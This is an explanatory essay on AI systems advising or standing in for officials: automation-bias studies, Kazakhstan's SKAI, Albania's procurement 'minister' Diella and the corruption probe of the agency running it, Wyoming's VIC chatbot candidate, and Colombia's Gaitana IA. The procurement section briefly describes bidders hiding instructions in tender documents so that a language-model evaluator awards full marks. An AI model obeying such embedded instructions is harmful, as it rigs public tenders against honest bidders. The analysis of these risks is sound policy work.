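The three Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked participants to make a hypothetical decision about renewing teachers' contracts. Some participants received a prediction from an algorithm, and others received an equivalent prediction from a human expert. Other evidence in the file pointed the other way. The experiments found no automation bias, meaning that participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. This was true of the 605 people in the first experiment, the 904 in the second and the civil servants in the third, but they may still have trusted both sources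 too much.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The researchers varied whether a recommendation matched the officers' professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that confirmed what they already thought, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Such officers would probably notice a strange mistake by the system, but they would be much less likely to question recommendations that matched their prejudices. This is a concern with a system that works from a board's past decisions.

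*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai and colleagues, 2023) studied about 1,900 criminal cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly varying whether the judge received an algorithm's risk assessment before deciding on the conditions of a defendant's release. The assessment made little difference overall to the judge's decisions. A judge who mostly ignores the assessment does not show automation bias, but the county also gains little from providing it.

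A conversational system may be harder to ignore, because it supplies an argument as well as a number. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a trial of such advice with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in AI. Half received sound advice from a language model on six cases. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. The trial was small, and diagnosing patients differs from making government policy. But the doctors were working in their own field and were free to reject the advice, and the errors still lowered their scores.

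The claim that humans decide is most convincing when an official knows the subject and receives a simple score on one case at a time. Cabinet and board members, by contrast, cover many subjects, read arguments in prose and work through long agendas. There is no good experiment on how ministers treat AI advice, but a government could run a small training exercise in which it plants a few wrong recommendations among sound ones and counts how many the ministers catch. It could also publish how often ministers overrule the system in real meetings. A low rate could mean either that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it, and the results of the exercise would help to tell which.

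### Private chatbots and public seats

Leaders can also take advice from AI without giving it a seat. In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he quite often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, asking, for example, what others had done or whether to think the complete opposite. The Guardian reported that critics included Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, who said Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. Kristersson's spokesman replied that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots.

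Asking a chatbot for the opposite view is sensible, and it may prevent lazy agreement better than an official opinion that nearly always supports the proposal. But Swedes knew their prime minister did this only because he mentioned it in an interview. They could not see what he had asked, what the chatbots had answered or whether the answers had changed his mind. SKAI at least has a name, an attendance record and, if the fund follows the law, minutes of its votes. QAMS could question the appointment because the fund had announced it.

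Officials' private use of chatbots does sometimes become public, however. In March 2025, New Scientist published some of the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, which it had obtained through a freedom of information request. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. SKAI's votes remain unpublished, even though it is a formal member of a state board.

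### Advising people whom voters cannot remove

Swedish voters who dislike how their prime minister takes advice can vote for another party, but Emirati citizens cannot vote out their government. The hereditary rulers of the seven emirates choose the president, and no elected parliament can remove the cabinet. Kazakhstan holds elections, but international observers found that its 2022 presidential election lacked real competition.

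In such a system, the objection that an AI adviser takes authority away from citizens is weaker if citizens never authorised the ministers it influences. The case for the adviser rests on results, and an authoritarian government might gain a good deal. Officials who fear their ruler tend to hide bad news, whereas an AI system has no career to protect and could report that a favourite project is failing.

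But the system would depend on figures from those same officials, and its operator could instruct it to omit whatever the ruler does not want to hear. The government has described only one of SKAI's contributions in detail. It was good news for the prime minister and apparently came from the fund's own figures.

Bad advice is also harder to expose and correct in these countries. New York had a free press, a council, an auditor and an election to deal with its chatbot. In Kazakhstan, a shareholders' association raised the problem and the regulator answered frankly, but nobody seems to have obtained a similar answer in the UAE. Even in Kazakhstan, only the government, as the fund's sole shareholder, can remove SKAI, and voters have little power to replace that government.

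## Albania's AI minister and who answers for its decisions

SKAI has one vote among eight, but Albania promised its AI system an office of its own. In September 2025, the government announced that Diella, then the assistant on a government website, would become minister for public procurement and rid tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for public contracts, of corruption. Diella does not appear to have scored or awarded a tender since, so nobody can judge it on results. Albania still had to decide at the start who would answer for such a minister. Prosecutors have since described how people allegedly rigged tenders at the agency that built Diella.

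### From website assistant to minister

Diella, whose name means "sun", went online in January 2025. The National Agency for Information Society, or AKSHI, built it to help people use e-Albania, the country's public services portal. According to GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption*, AKSHI used Azure OpenAI and Microsoft models, so the underlying technology came from American companies. Semini (2025) reported in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* that Diella had helped people with about a million enquiries and documents by September.

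On 11 September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama, who had won a fourth term that May, presented the AI system Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Diella would oversee all public procurement, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025). *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, described the job as assessing each bid independently and objectively, and quoted Rama's promise of "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption".

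A week later, parliament watched a three-minute speech by Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress, on two large screens. It included the line that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition then boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament.

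Rama has since described a much smaller job for Diella. At the presentation of a platform for start-ups, he said that it only processes data and supplies quick answers. "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" he said, according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*.

Diella was still in its post in November 2026, when the government launched a centralised system for public purchasing. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that the avatar introduced the system in a video. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and that Diella will manage a virtual file on each business so that companies no longer have to gather papers for every bid. On 17 November, Kokonozi (2026) reported for the public broadcaster, in *Prokurimet publike me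 asistent të ri virtual*, that a second AI system, Gjoni, would soon join Diella.

### Has it ever scored a tender?

Diella had probably not been scoring bids when Rama announced a second system, Gjoni. He still spoke of AI's control over procurement as something to come, and he hoped that people would start to believe in "rightful winners and deserving losers" once Gjoni was working, as Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reported. Delina Ibrahimaj, the economy minister, has also set a target of bringing AI into procurement by autumn of the following year. Her statement, in the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, is undated, but the target would make no sense if Diella had already been scoring bids.

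Diella may never handle procurement. In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, a policy paper for the European Movement Albania, Brojka (2026) concluded that AKSHI would buy a different system for that work, and described Rama's announcement as political communication bordering on PR.

However, *Ministryně bez těla a bez emocí*, an article in the Czech weekly Respekt, reported that Diella already assesses public contracts. The news site Charter97 relayed a December 2025 analysis by experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations, who found that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. The analysis came only three months after Diella's appointment, which is very little time for such an effect to show. There appears to be no published tender with a score from Diella, though a single example would settle whether it assesses contracts.

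### What the president signed

President Bajram Begaj never appointed Diella as a minister. On 12 September 2025, he signed a decree making Rama prime minister. According to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*, the decree's second article also gave Rama responsibility for the virtual ministry, and the later decree naming the other ministers left Diella out. The Albanian Government's account of the swearing-in also lists Rama as responsible for the virtual ministry's "establishment and functioning". Legally, then, Diella looks more like the prime minister's project than a member of his cabinet.

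The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment ridiculous and unconstitutional. Its leader, Sali Berisha, announced that the party would take the decree to the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*. The party had a good argument, because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible to sit in parliament, which only citizens are, and Diella's own speech included the words "True I have no citizenship".

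The government could reply that the rule does not apply because the president gave the job to Rama, not Diella. When journalists asked about the legal basis, the president's office responded similarly, saying that the article assigned the prime minister a specific function. This argument might well succeed in court, but the government would have to concede that Diella is not legally a minister. No court seems to have ruled on the decree.

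### Rama's case

Rama was trying to solve a real corruption problem. Albania ranks 91st of 182 countries on Transparency International's corruption index. Brojka cites figures showing that 30 former high officials have faced prosecution in corruption cases and that courts have convicted ten. The European Union, which Albania hopes to join by 2030, has made fighting corruption one of its main conditions for membership.

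His argument also fits the country. He told the New York Times in January 2026, in an interview that Ta Nea quotes, that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and isn't afraid of reprisals. He called Albania "a country of cousins", where it is hard to keep dealings fair. In a country of 2.3 million people, even an honest official may know a bidder or a bidder's relative. That official would usually step aside, but the replacement may also have a relative in the business.

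E-Albania is a precedent for Diella. McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that moving services online reduced people's face-to-face dealings with bureaucrats, which gave bureaucrats fewer chances to ask for bribes. It also quotes Andi Hoxhaj, an anti-corruption expert at King's College London, who thinks Diella is "worth exploring" if it could help reduce bribery.

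An AI evaluator would also be easier to test than a committee. An auditor could submit the same bid a hundred times under different company names and see whether the score changed. This test wouldn't work on a committee because its members would remember the bid.

### A tender from start to finish

How much corruption AI would remove depends on where in the procurement process the corruption happens. Albania amended its procurement law in 2024 to allow AI at several stages. According to Brojka, AI may help to draft tender documents, support electronic auctions, pause and restart tenders after complaints, and monitor contracts. The amendments don't specify what kind of AI.

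The ministry first writes a specification of what it wants to buy. Much corruption starts at this stage. An official who wants a friend's company to win can privately tell the friend to stock up, then demand delivery within ten days. Officials can also inflate the budget. A language model could draft a specification in minutes and point out any requirement that only one supplier can meet, but it would normally include a ten-day deadline if an official told it to. To catch such requirements, somebody outside the ministry would have to run the check and have the power to stop the tender.

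Next, the ministry decides which bidders are eligible by checking such things as tax certificates and past contracts. A corrupt official can exclude one bidder over a missing stamp and overlook the same fault in a favourite's bid. Software would help a good deal because it can apply the same rule to every bid and search company registers for bidders that share an owner. An ordinary database could do much of this without a language model. Diella's virtual files should also make it harder to exclude a company over lost papers, but anyone with permission to edit the files could disqualify a company without touching its bid.

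The ministry then scores the bids. Suppose company A offers the laptops for €900,000, and company B offers better ones for €1 million. The price score is the lowest price divided by the bidder's own price, times 100, so A gets 100 and B gets 90. A gets 70 for quality and B gets 90. The winner depends on how much each score counts.

| Weight of price and quality | Company A | Company B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
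| 70% and 30% | 70 + 21 = 91 | 63 + 27 = 90 | A |
| 60% and 40% | 60 + 28 = 88 | 54 + 36 = 90 | B |

With the second set of weights, the ministry pays €100,000 more, even though neither the bids nor the scores have changed. A machine would do the arithmetic correctly both times, but an official who knew roughly what each company planned to offer could choose the weights that made a particular company win.

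An AI evaluator could do the most good in scoring the quality of bids, because a bidder can bribe or frighten the people who normally give those scores. A procurement expert whom Brojka interviewed suggested using AI to guide evaluators with detailed questions and to replace vague grades such as "sufficient" with numbers. But the operator could still write a system prompt that rewards whatever the favoured company is good at. A bidder might also hide instructions in its documents to give it full marks, since language models sometimes follow instructions in material they are only meant to assess. And if AKSHI trained the system on past tenders, it could learn to favour the companies that corrupt officials used to choose. Brojka warns that this would repeat the old corruption and help to legitimise it.

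That warning helps to explain the opposition's accusation in 2025 that the government would use Diella to hide corruption. Semini notes that the opposition did not explain how. A company that loses a tender judged by a human committee can accuse the members of favouritism, whereas one that loses a tender scored by Diella sees a correct calculation. The official who chose the weights can truthfully deny having changed the scores.

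After the scoring, an official has to sign the contract or cancel the tender. Software could publish the scores beside the award, so anyone could see if the ministry picked the second-best bid. But this only works for tenders that go through the software. Tirana Times, drawing on the investigators' file, describes secret tenders at AKSHI, and a system that scores open competitions would never receive those bids.

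When a losing company appeals, the amended law lets software pause the tender automatically, which would stop officials from ignoring an inconvenient complaint. But prosecutors suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders, according to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). An automatic system might have restarted those tenders once he withdrew the appeals. A better one would have flagged a company that suddenly dropped so many appeals, but a human investigator would still have had to find out why.

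Corruption can continue after a contract is signed, for example through invoices for work that nobody did. AI may be most useful here, since a model can read far more invoices than an auditor can. Brojka describes Alice, a Brazilian system that detects fraud in public purchasing, and a Spanish early-warning system for suspicious tenders, created by academics and citizens. Neither system required making an AI a minister. Outsiders can also run such tools, so a corrupt ministry would not be in charge of checking itself.

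### The investigation of AKSHI

AKSHI controls Diella and much of the government's other digital infrastructure. In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors carried out an operation against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director, who were both placed under house arrest. Tirana Times reported that prosecutors suspected the two officials of belonging to a criminal group that systematically manipulated the agency's tenders. The prosecutors accused two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, of leading the group. Rama responded, "we have to wait and see", according to Koha.

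In April 2026, a special court ordered the seizure of assets belonging to several of the suspects. According to Alfa Press' *"Wine boxes" filled with 100, 200 and 500 euro banknotes* (2026), the court acted on "reasonable suspicion", which is a much lower standard than a conviction requires. By mid-August, the seizures had passed €40 million. Prosecutors accused senior officials of taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes, according to bne IntelliNews' summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The director, her deputy and the owners of two technology companies faced charges, but prosecutors had not indicted anyone. Agasi was arrested on 26 August, after prosecutors had sought him for months, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026).

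These are allegations, and at that point no court had found that anyone at AKSHI had rigged a tender. The suspect contracts did not include Diella's development, and even convictions would not show that anyone had tampered with Diella.

But the case weakens the claim that an AI minister is incorruptible, since the people who run it can still take bribes. If Brojka is right about the plans, AKSHI would also run the tender for the new anti-corruption procurement system, even though prosecutors are investigating the agency's tenders. Replacing the managers would not be enough, because their successors could still change the system prompt or see bids early. It would be safer to split these powers, for example by publishing the prompt and having the state's auditors keep the records.

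### Who explains, who asks and who can lose a job

According to Bovens, accountability requires an explanation, a body that can question it, and consequences. Rama has promised considerable explanation. In November 2026, he said that "the process will not be closed off on Diella's screen" and that losing bidders would be able to check every page by hand. This valuable safeguard goes further than the original announcement, but it would work best if the pages also showed who set the criteria and what instructions the model received. AKSHI's record so far is less encouraging, as it had not answered Brojka's questions about the use of AI in procurement when the paper appeared in May.

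Parliament has watched Diella give a speech but does not seem to have questioned it. A committee could type in questions, but the answers would come from a system AKSHI configured, so the committee would learn more by questioning AKSHI's engineers and Rama.

Anila Bisha, the actress who provided Diella's face and voice, has taken the government to court and is claiming €1 million from it and Rama. She had signed a contract allowing the state to use her image for the assistant on e-Albania, but says she never agreed to become a minister. She told Reuters that she suffers online harassment and that people in the street now call her Diella and think she belongs to the government. The government denies misusing her likeness. By March 2026, the Administrative Court of Tirana had refused to suspend Diella immediately but had agreed to hear the case, according to Ta Nea.

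Whatever the court decides, Bisha could easily identify whom to sue because people in the government chose to reuse her face. A judge can order them to stop or make the state pay. A company that lost a tender because of a rigged specification would be in a similar position if it could find out who wrote the specification.

Consequences are harder to impose when the complaint is about the AI minister's own conduct. Suspending a human minister warns other ministers, but an order to switch Diella off could warn only the people who deploy it. In February 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court left in place a lower court's suspension of Belinda Balluku, the deputy prime minister, whose immunity prosecutors wanted parliament to lift. Tirana Times' *Deputy Prime Minister Resuspended By Court Ruling* (2026) described a deep conflict between the government and the judiciary over the case.

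### Can anyone be to blame?

Suppose an AI minister gives a small road builder 40 points for quality instead of the 80 it deserved. The company loses a €2 million contract and goes bankrupt. Nobody took a bribe or wrote a biased prompt. Philosophers see a responsibility gap in cases like this. Discussing Diella, DW asked what happens to responsibility "when power has no human face".

The argument starts from the idea that we can fairly blame people for a harm only if they intended it or could have foreseen and prevented it. Rama never saw the bid. AKSHI's engineers tested the system on other bids and had no way to predict this score. The developer of the underlying model did not know that anyone would use it to judge Albanian road builders. The model produced the score, but it cannot understand blame or suffer from punishment. So nobody is to blame for the wrong the company suffered.

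Some of a machine's errors would be serious wrongs if a person committed them. An evaluator who deliberately marked down every company from one region would be guilty of discrimination. A model might do the same because of a pattern in its training text that nobody intended or noticed, and the companies would be treated just as unfairly, but nobody would be guilty. This differs from a human evaluator's honest mistake, where we don't usually conclude that something is missing when nobody deserves blame.

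The main reply, from deflationists, is that a government can answer for appointing a system it cannot predict. On this view, Rama remains fully responsible, because he would be taking the risk on behalf of the people whose livelihoods depend on the machine. Similarly, the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible when it bites someone, even if he could not predict whom it would bite. Ministers have long answered for things they did not do themselves. For example, Thomas Dugdale, Britain's agriculture minister, resigned in 1954 over his department's handling of farmland at Crichel Down. The Albanian president's decree supports this reply by naming Rama as responsible for the virtual ministry.

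The reply seems right about political responsibility and compensation. Parliament can demand an explanation from Rama, and the law could make the state compensate the road builder whether or not anyone meant harm. Such a law would be a good idea, because Brojka found that the 2024 amendments do not specify which institution is liable when an AI system goes wrong.

The reply is less convincing about guilt. Prosecutors allege that Agasi and Beqiraj violated equality in public tenders, among other offences. With human suspects, prosecutors can look for messages, meetings and money that show intent. If a model treated bidders unequally by itself, there might be no such evidence because nobody intended it. Rama could be reckless for appointing a badly tested system, but that is a different wrong from rigging a road contract and might not be a crime.

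How easily the responsible person can be removed also matters. A parliament is unlikely to bring down a prime minister over one road contract among the many tenders a country holds each year. An ordinary procurement minister is much easier to dismiss, and disciplining the official who signed the award is easier still. By taking direct responsibility for the virtual ministry, Rama gave the public a clear person to blame, but he is also the hardest person in the government to remove. His majority had just approved the whole programme with 82 votes.

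The law could deal with much of this by requiring a named official to sign each award, with the right to reject the machine's score and enough time to check it. An official who approved a bad score without reading the bid would then be negligent in the ordinary sense. But that official could also favor friends and relatives or take bribes. Rama's assurance that "we decide for her" has the same problem. If people make the decisions, someone can be held responsible, but Albania still depends on the honesty of the officials Diella was meant to replace.

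## The Cheyenne candidate who promised to obey a chatbot

Diella got its title from a prime minister, but Victor Miller asked voters to put a chatbot in office. In 2024, Miller, a 42-year-old library worker, ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, a city of about 65,000 people, and promised that a chatbot called VIC would make every decision. Officials kept VIC's name off the ballot but let Miller stand as its human proxy, and he lost badly.

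### What Miller promised

VIC, short for Virtual Integrated Citizen, was a customised version of ChatGPT. Miller gave it thousands of documents from council meetings, according to Live Science's *OpenAI shuts down AI agent that was 'running for mayor' in Wyoming*. He called himself a "meat avatar", a human body for the machine to act through. As mayor, he would shake hands and attend ribbon-cuttings while VIC decided whether to sign or veto legislation, according to Fox Business' *Wyoming mayoral candidate promises to let OpenAI bot govern capital city*.

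Miller offered to point a camera at his laptop to prove that he was obeying VIC, according to *Meet VIC, Wyoming’s First AI Candidate Running For Cheyenne Mayor* (Wolfson, 2024). The camera would have recorded VIC's answers, but not which documents Miller had left out or how often he had already asked the same question. Miller also said that he would have no more influence over VIC than any other resident, but he was its operator. He had told it never to change its votes and to be sceptical of lofty proposals, an instruction that could by itself determine whether Cheyenne builds a new library.

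Accounts of who would be in charge differed even before the election. When Wolfson asked about the lack of a human touch, VIC's answer described a partnership with a team led by Miller. Miller rejected this, saying VIC would make all the decisions and was just "humble bragging".

Miller got the idea from a dispute over public records. The city attorney had told him he could not request records anonymously, but the state ombudsman agreed with him that no Wyoming law prevented it. The city eventually gave him the records as an exception. Miller thought an AI system would have known the law. He may be right, but the city attorney could have consulted such a system, or the ombudsman, without an AI system becoming mayor.

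The sitting mayor, Patrick Collins, said he was happy to use AI as a tool but that the job also depended on dealing with people. He had taken over a city government full of infighting and calmed it through personal contact. This would have been difficult under Miller's arrangement, because a council member seeking a compromise would have had to approach either Miller, who had promised not to decide anything, or a chatbot instructed never to change its votes.

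### Who was on the ballot

Miller filed his candidacy on 31 May 2024, and the city listed the candidate as "VIC". On 10 June, Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected in a letter to Cheyenne's city clerk, Kristina Jones. Wolfson (2024) quotes from the letter in *Chuck Gray Wants To Shut Down Wyoming's First AI Candidate*. Gray accepted that Miller was a registered voter and a "qualified elector", which Wyoming requires of every candidate. He argued that VIC was neither, because it was not a real person, an adult or a US citizen. He added that putting "VIC" on the form instead of a full name might itself be unlawful.

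Jones replied two days later that she disagreed. Miller had completed the paperwork in person and met the requirements. Even if he had decided to take direction from a bot, she wrote, "he is still the candidate for election per his application" (Wolfson, 2024, *Cheyenne City Clerk Says Artificial Intelligence Candidate For Mayor Is OK*).

Gray and Jones both thought that Miller was eligible, and neither claimed that a machine was. They disagreed about whether Miller or VIC had applied. Debra Lee, the county clerk, settled the matter on 5 July in her *Statement on Laramie County ballot and Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (Lee, 2024). Miller would appear on the ballot under his own name, and VIC would not appear. Wyoming may let candidates use the name by which people generally know them, but Lee found that people did not generally know Miller as VIC. He had repeatedly told interviewers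 that he and the program were separate.

Miller responded by renaming the bot VICTOR, for "Virtual Integrated Citizen, The Official Robot", and kept campaigning on the same promise. In the primary on 20 August, he received 327 of 11,036 votes, about 3%, and came fourth of six, according to Laramie County's *Election Summary Results Report* (2024). Collins received 6,286. Miller's votes are hard to interpret because the ballot did not mention AI. Some voters may have wanted a chatbot as mayor, while others may have been protesting or enjoying the joke.

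Miller tried again in 2026, this time for the US Senate, and asked to appear on the ballot as "Victor". Gray's office told him to resubmit the form and clarify that he was a qualified elector and not a bot, but he did not. On 29 May, a federal court refused to intervene and found that he was unlikely to win his case, according to the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot* (2026). *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot* (McFarland, 2026) reports Miller's complaint that officials asked no other candidate to confirm being a person. Judge Alan Johnson dismissed the case without prejudice on 22 September, so Miller can file it again (Wyoming Public Media, *Judge denies Wyoming AI candidate*, 2026).

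Miller's nephew Landon made the same promise that year and had less trouble. He registered for a seat on Cheyenne's city council under his full name, and the city listed him as one of nine candidates, according to KOWB's *Artificial Intelligence Run For Wyoming U.S. Senate Seat Rejected*. Someone else won the seat, but if Landon had won, VIC could have controlled a vote on the council even though it wasn't eligible for one.

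### Could anyone hold him to it?

If Miller had become mayor and signed a budget against VIC's recommendation to veto it, a voter who had believed his promise would almost certainly have had no legal remedy. American courts do not treat campaign promises as contracts and generally refuse to enforce private agreements about how an official will use public power.

A legislature can make some political promises binding. In *Chiafalo v. Washington* (2020), the Supreme Court let Washington State fine presidential electors who broke their pledge to support their party's candidate. No such law covered a mayor's promise to obey a chatbot, so Miller could have stopped obeying VIC on his first day in office. He seemed to understand this, telling Wolfson, "Obviously, if you're voting for VIC, you're voting for Victor Miller," and adding that voters would need to trust him.

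This is good for everyone in Cheyenne except those who wanted a machine as mayor. Miller would have had the right to refuse a disastrous recommendation from VIC, and he would have remained responsible for whatever he signed, much as Rama remains responsible for Diella.

It is less clear whether keeping the promise would have been an unlawful transfer of power. Under a long-standing principle of American public law, officials may delegate routine tasks, but not the judgement the law entrusts to them, unless a statute allows it. An ordinance that made VIC's output binding on the mayor would probably have failed for this reason. Miller's plan was harder to challenge because he would have signed every document himself. A mayor may normally veto an ordinance for a foolish reason, and doing so because a chatbot said to may be no worse in law than doing so on a hunch.

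Decisions that follow a formal hearing are different. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a case about fees that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed for traders at the Kansas City stockyards, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", though staff could sift and analyse the evidence first. Straight Arrow's *AI-assisted mayoral candidate in Wyoming sparks legal questions* reports that Miller said VIC would vote on "big, thick documents that I'm not going to read". If he had decided a disputed licence that way, the losing side could have used that statement to challenge the decision in court.

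However, when the stockyards dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the justices ruled that nobody should have questioned the Secretary about how he reached his decision. An official who secretly follows a chatbot may therefore be safer from legal challenge than one who, like Miller, admits it.

Some countries have clearer rules for their national parliaments. Germany's constitution frees members of the Bundestag from orders and instructions, and France's declares binding mandates void. A member of either parliament could still choose to do whatever a chatbot recommended, but nobody could require them to.

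### A party line, a consultant and a chatbot

Miller's defenders could fairly point out that politicians already follow instructions. A legislator who always votes with the party may read as few documents as Miller planned to, and many mayors rely on consultants.

Voters can read a party's programme and look up how it governed last time, and its leaders usually have to face voters too. VIC's platform consisted mostly of headings such as "sustainable growth", with few positions on particular issues. Its voters would have approved a way of making decisions with little idea of what the decisions would be. Party members can also warn their leaders that a policy will ruin the members' chances in their own districts, and they sometimes win concessions. Miller could have typed such a warning into VIC, but VIC, unlike a party, had no seats at risk.

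The main protection in using a consultant is that the client can reject the advice. Miller gave up that protection by promising to follow VIC's advice even when he thought it was wrong. A candidate who promises to follow the votes of an app's users, as in Colombia, at least takes instructions from people.

### When the developer closes the account

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, disrupted VIC more than Wyoming's election officials did. On 18 June 2024, it cut off public access to the bot for violating its policy against political campaigning, according to Live Science. Miller could still use VIC himself until OpenAI closed his account, shortly before he was due to present the bot to voters at a library. The day before the event, he opened another account with a different email address and built a second VIC, Fox Business reported. The replacement was still running the day after the election,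 Miller said in *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* (Thier, 2024).

OpenAI's ban was therefore a poor way to keep AI out of the race. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution pointed out that other companies had no such policy, which made it nearly impossible to shut the campaign down. But even a brief loss of access to a chatbot could matter a great deal to a sitting official who relied on it.

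Suppose Miller had become mayor and OpenAI had closed his account the evening before the deadline to veto an ordinance. He could have broken his promise and decided for himself. He could have let the deadline pass, but that would also have decided the matter. Or he could have asked another model, which might have given a different answer. The voters would not have chosen that model, and Miller could have tried several until one agreed with him.

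OpenAI cited a policy on campaigning, which might not have applied to a mayor until he sought re-election. But a company can change its terms unless a contract prevents it. A city could negotiate a long notice period and the right to keep using the same version, but Miller had an ordinary account without those protections.

Running a downloadable model on his own computer would have solved this problem. Miller told Wired in 2024 that he would switch to Meta's Llama 3 if OpenAI cut him off, and Meta could not have switched off a copy he had downloaded. But Meta has since been building a data centre in Cheyenne, and city officials have been considering how to limit its impact on nearby residents, according to Shortgo's *Cheyenne election results* (2026). A mayor who obeyed Llama would be asking Meta's model how strictly to treat Meta, and residents would have good reason to wonder whether the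 advice was fair, even if it was.

Miller has since been working on a custom AI system for governing, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (2026). That could make him less dependent on OpenAI, but it would also give him more control over a system he says would govern independently of him.

### Laws on AI personhood

Several American states have passed laws to stop AI systems from gaining legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property, make contracts and sue. Idaho did this in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient, denying them personhood and forbidding them to marry, own property or serve as a company's officer, director or manager. The bill had not become law by the end of 2025, and it will lapse unless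 the legislature passes it before the session ends on 31 December 2026.

None of these measures would have stopped Miller, because he is a person. They would have made little difference to VIC either, since Wyoming already required candidates to be qualified electors. Even companies, which have legal personhood, cannot run for mayor. The Ohio bill's restriction on company directors would have more effect if an Ohio company tried to give a board seat to a system like SKAI.

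Daniel Singh, a state representative from Cheyenne, was not worried about future AI candidates because Wyoming's existing rule already excluded them, according to Cowboy State Daily's *AI Candidate Can Run For Cheyenne Mayor, But Won’t Be On Ballot* (2024). He was right that the rule keeps machines off the ballot, but it does not cover human proxies, and Landon Miller's candidacy two years later showed how easily a proxy could comply with it.

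A law against promising to obey an AI system would face serious constitutional problems. Kentucky's courts voided a candidate's election because he had promised to take a lower salary, but the Supreme Court reversed on free speech grounds in *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982). The Court also held in *U.S. Term Limits v. Thornton* (1995) that states cannot add their own qualifications for members of Congress, so a state ban on proxies probably could not have applied to Miller's Senate campaign.

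A state could more easily regulate what officials do once in office. It could require them to keep their exchanges with AI systems as public records, and to explain in their own words decisions that affect particular people. The records would reveal much more about a mayor who secretly followed a chatbot than about Miller, who said openly that he would rely on VIC. His would have shown mainly what he typed and how often he asked.

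## Colombia's AI candidate and how much support such candidates have

Victor Miller promised to let a chatbot make his decisions. The campaign for Gaitana IA, an AI avatar that ran for Colombia's Congress in early 2026, promised instead that the avatar's users would vote on every bill and that the people holding any seats it won would follow the majority. On 8 March, Gaitana IA won fewer than 3,000 votes and no seat. Surveys find much wider support for giving AI some part in political decisions, though few people want it to replace politicians.

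### The avatar and the people behind it

Colombia reserves two Senate seats and one House seat for Indigenous peoples. Any voter may vote for these seats instead of the ordinary ones, according to El País' *Gaitana IA, la candidatura hecha con inteligencia artificial* (2026). The AI candidate Gaitana appeared on the ballot as "IA", the Spanish abbreviation for AI, among 20 options for the Senate and 15 for the House. Its Senate votes counted for Carlos Redondo, a mechatronics engineer with ties to the Zenú people, and its House votes for Alba Luz Rincón, an Embera-Katío sociologist. La Nación's *Quién es “Gaitana”* quotes an election official explaining that, legally, the candidate was a person who campaigned through AI.

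The avatar was a blue-skinned woman who shared her name with a 16th-century Indigenous leader. In *‘Gaitana IA’* (Acosta, 2026), Natalia Aase, one of the project's founders, said that Zenú people aged 14 to 25 had developed it in the coastal municipality of Coveñas. They wanted a digital version of a local custom in which men, women and young people sit around tables and discuss a subject, such as fishing or women's health, until they agree.

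It is unclear how much AI the project involved. Aase said that Gaitana was "not ChatGPT" and only organised what its users wrote. But Ynet's *AI enters politics* describes a plan for it to turn a 200-page bill into five infographics, which would require a person or a program to summarise the bill. If a language model wrote the summary, it could sway the vote much as SKAI's opinions could in Kazakhstan.

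According to Acosta, Gaitana received less than 2% of the votes for the Indigenous seat. An equal split among the 20 Senate options would have given each 5%. Redondo had claimed more than 10,000 users for the chatbot, at least three times the number of votes it received. Some users may have been too young to vote, and signing up is much easier than choosing a senator.

### How 310 people could decide a senator's vote

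Under the plan Ynet describes, users would view the infographics and reply with their opinions. The software would sort the replies into yes and no, and whichever side had more than 50% would determine the vote in Congress.

Suppose Gaitana has 10,000 users, 600 of them reply, and 310 support the bill. That is 51.7% of the replies, so Redondo votes yes, but the 310 supporters are only 3.1% of the users. Even if the 600 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, so most of the 10,000 could easily be against the bill. The sample would not be random, because people with spare time and strong opinions would be more likely to reply. However, an ordinary senator might not consult anyone about the bill.

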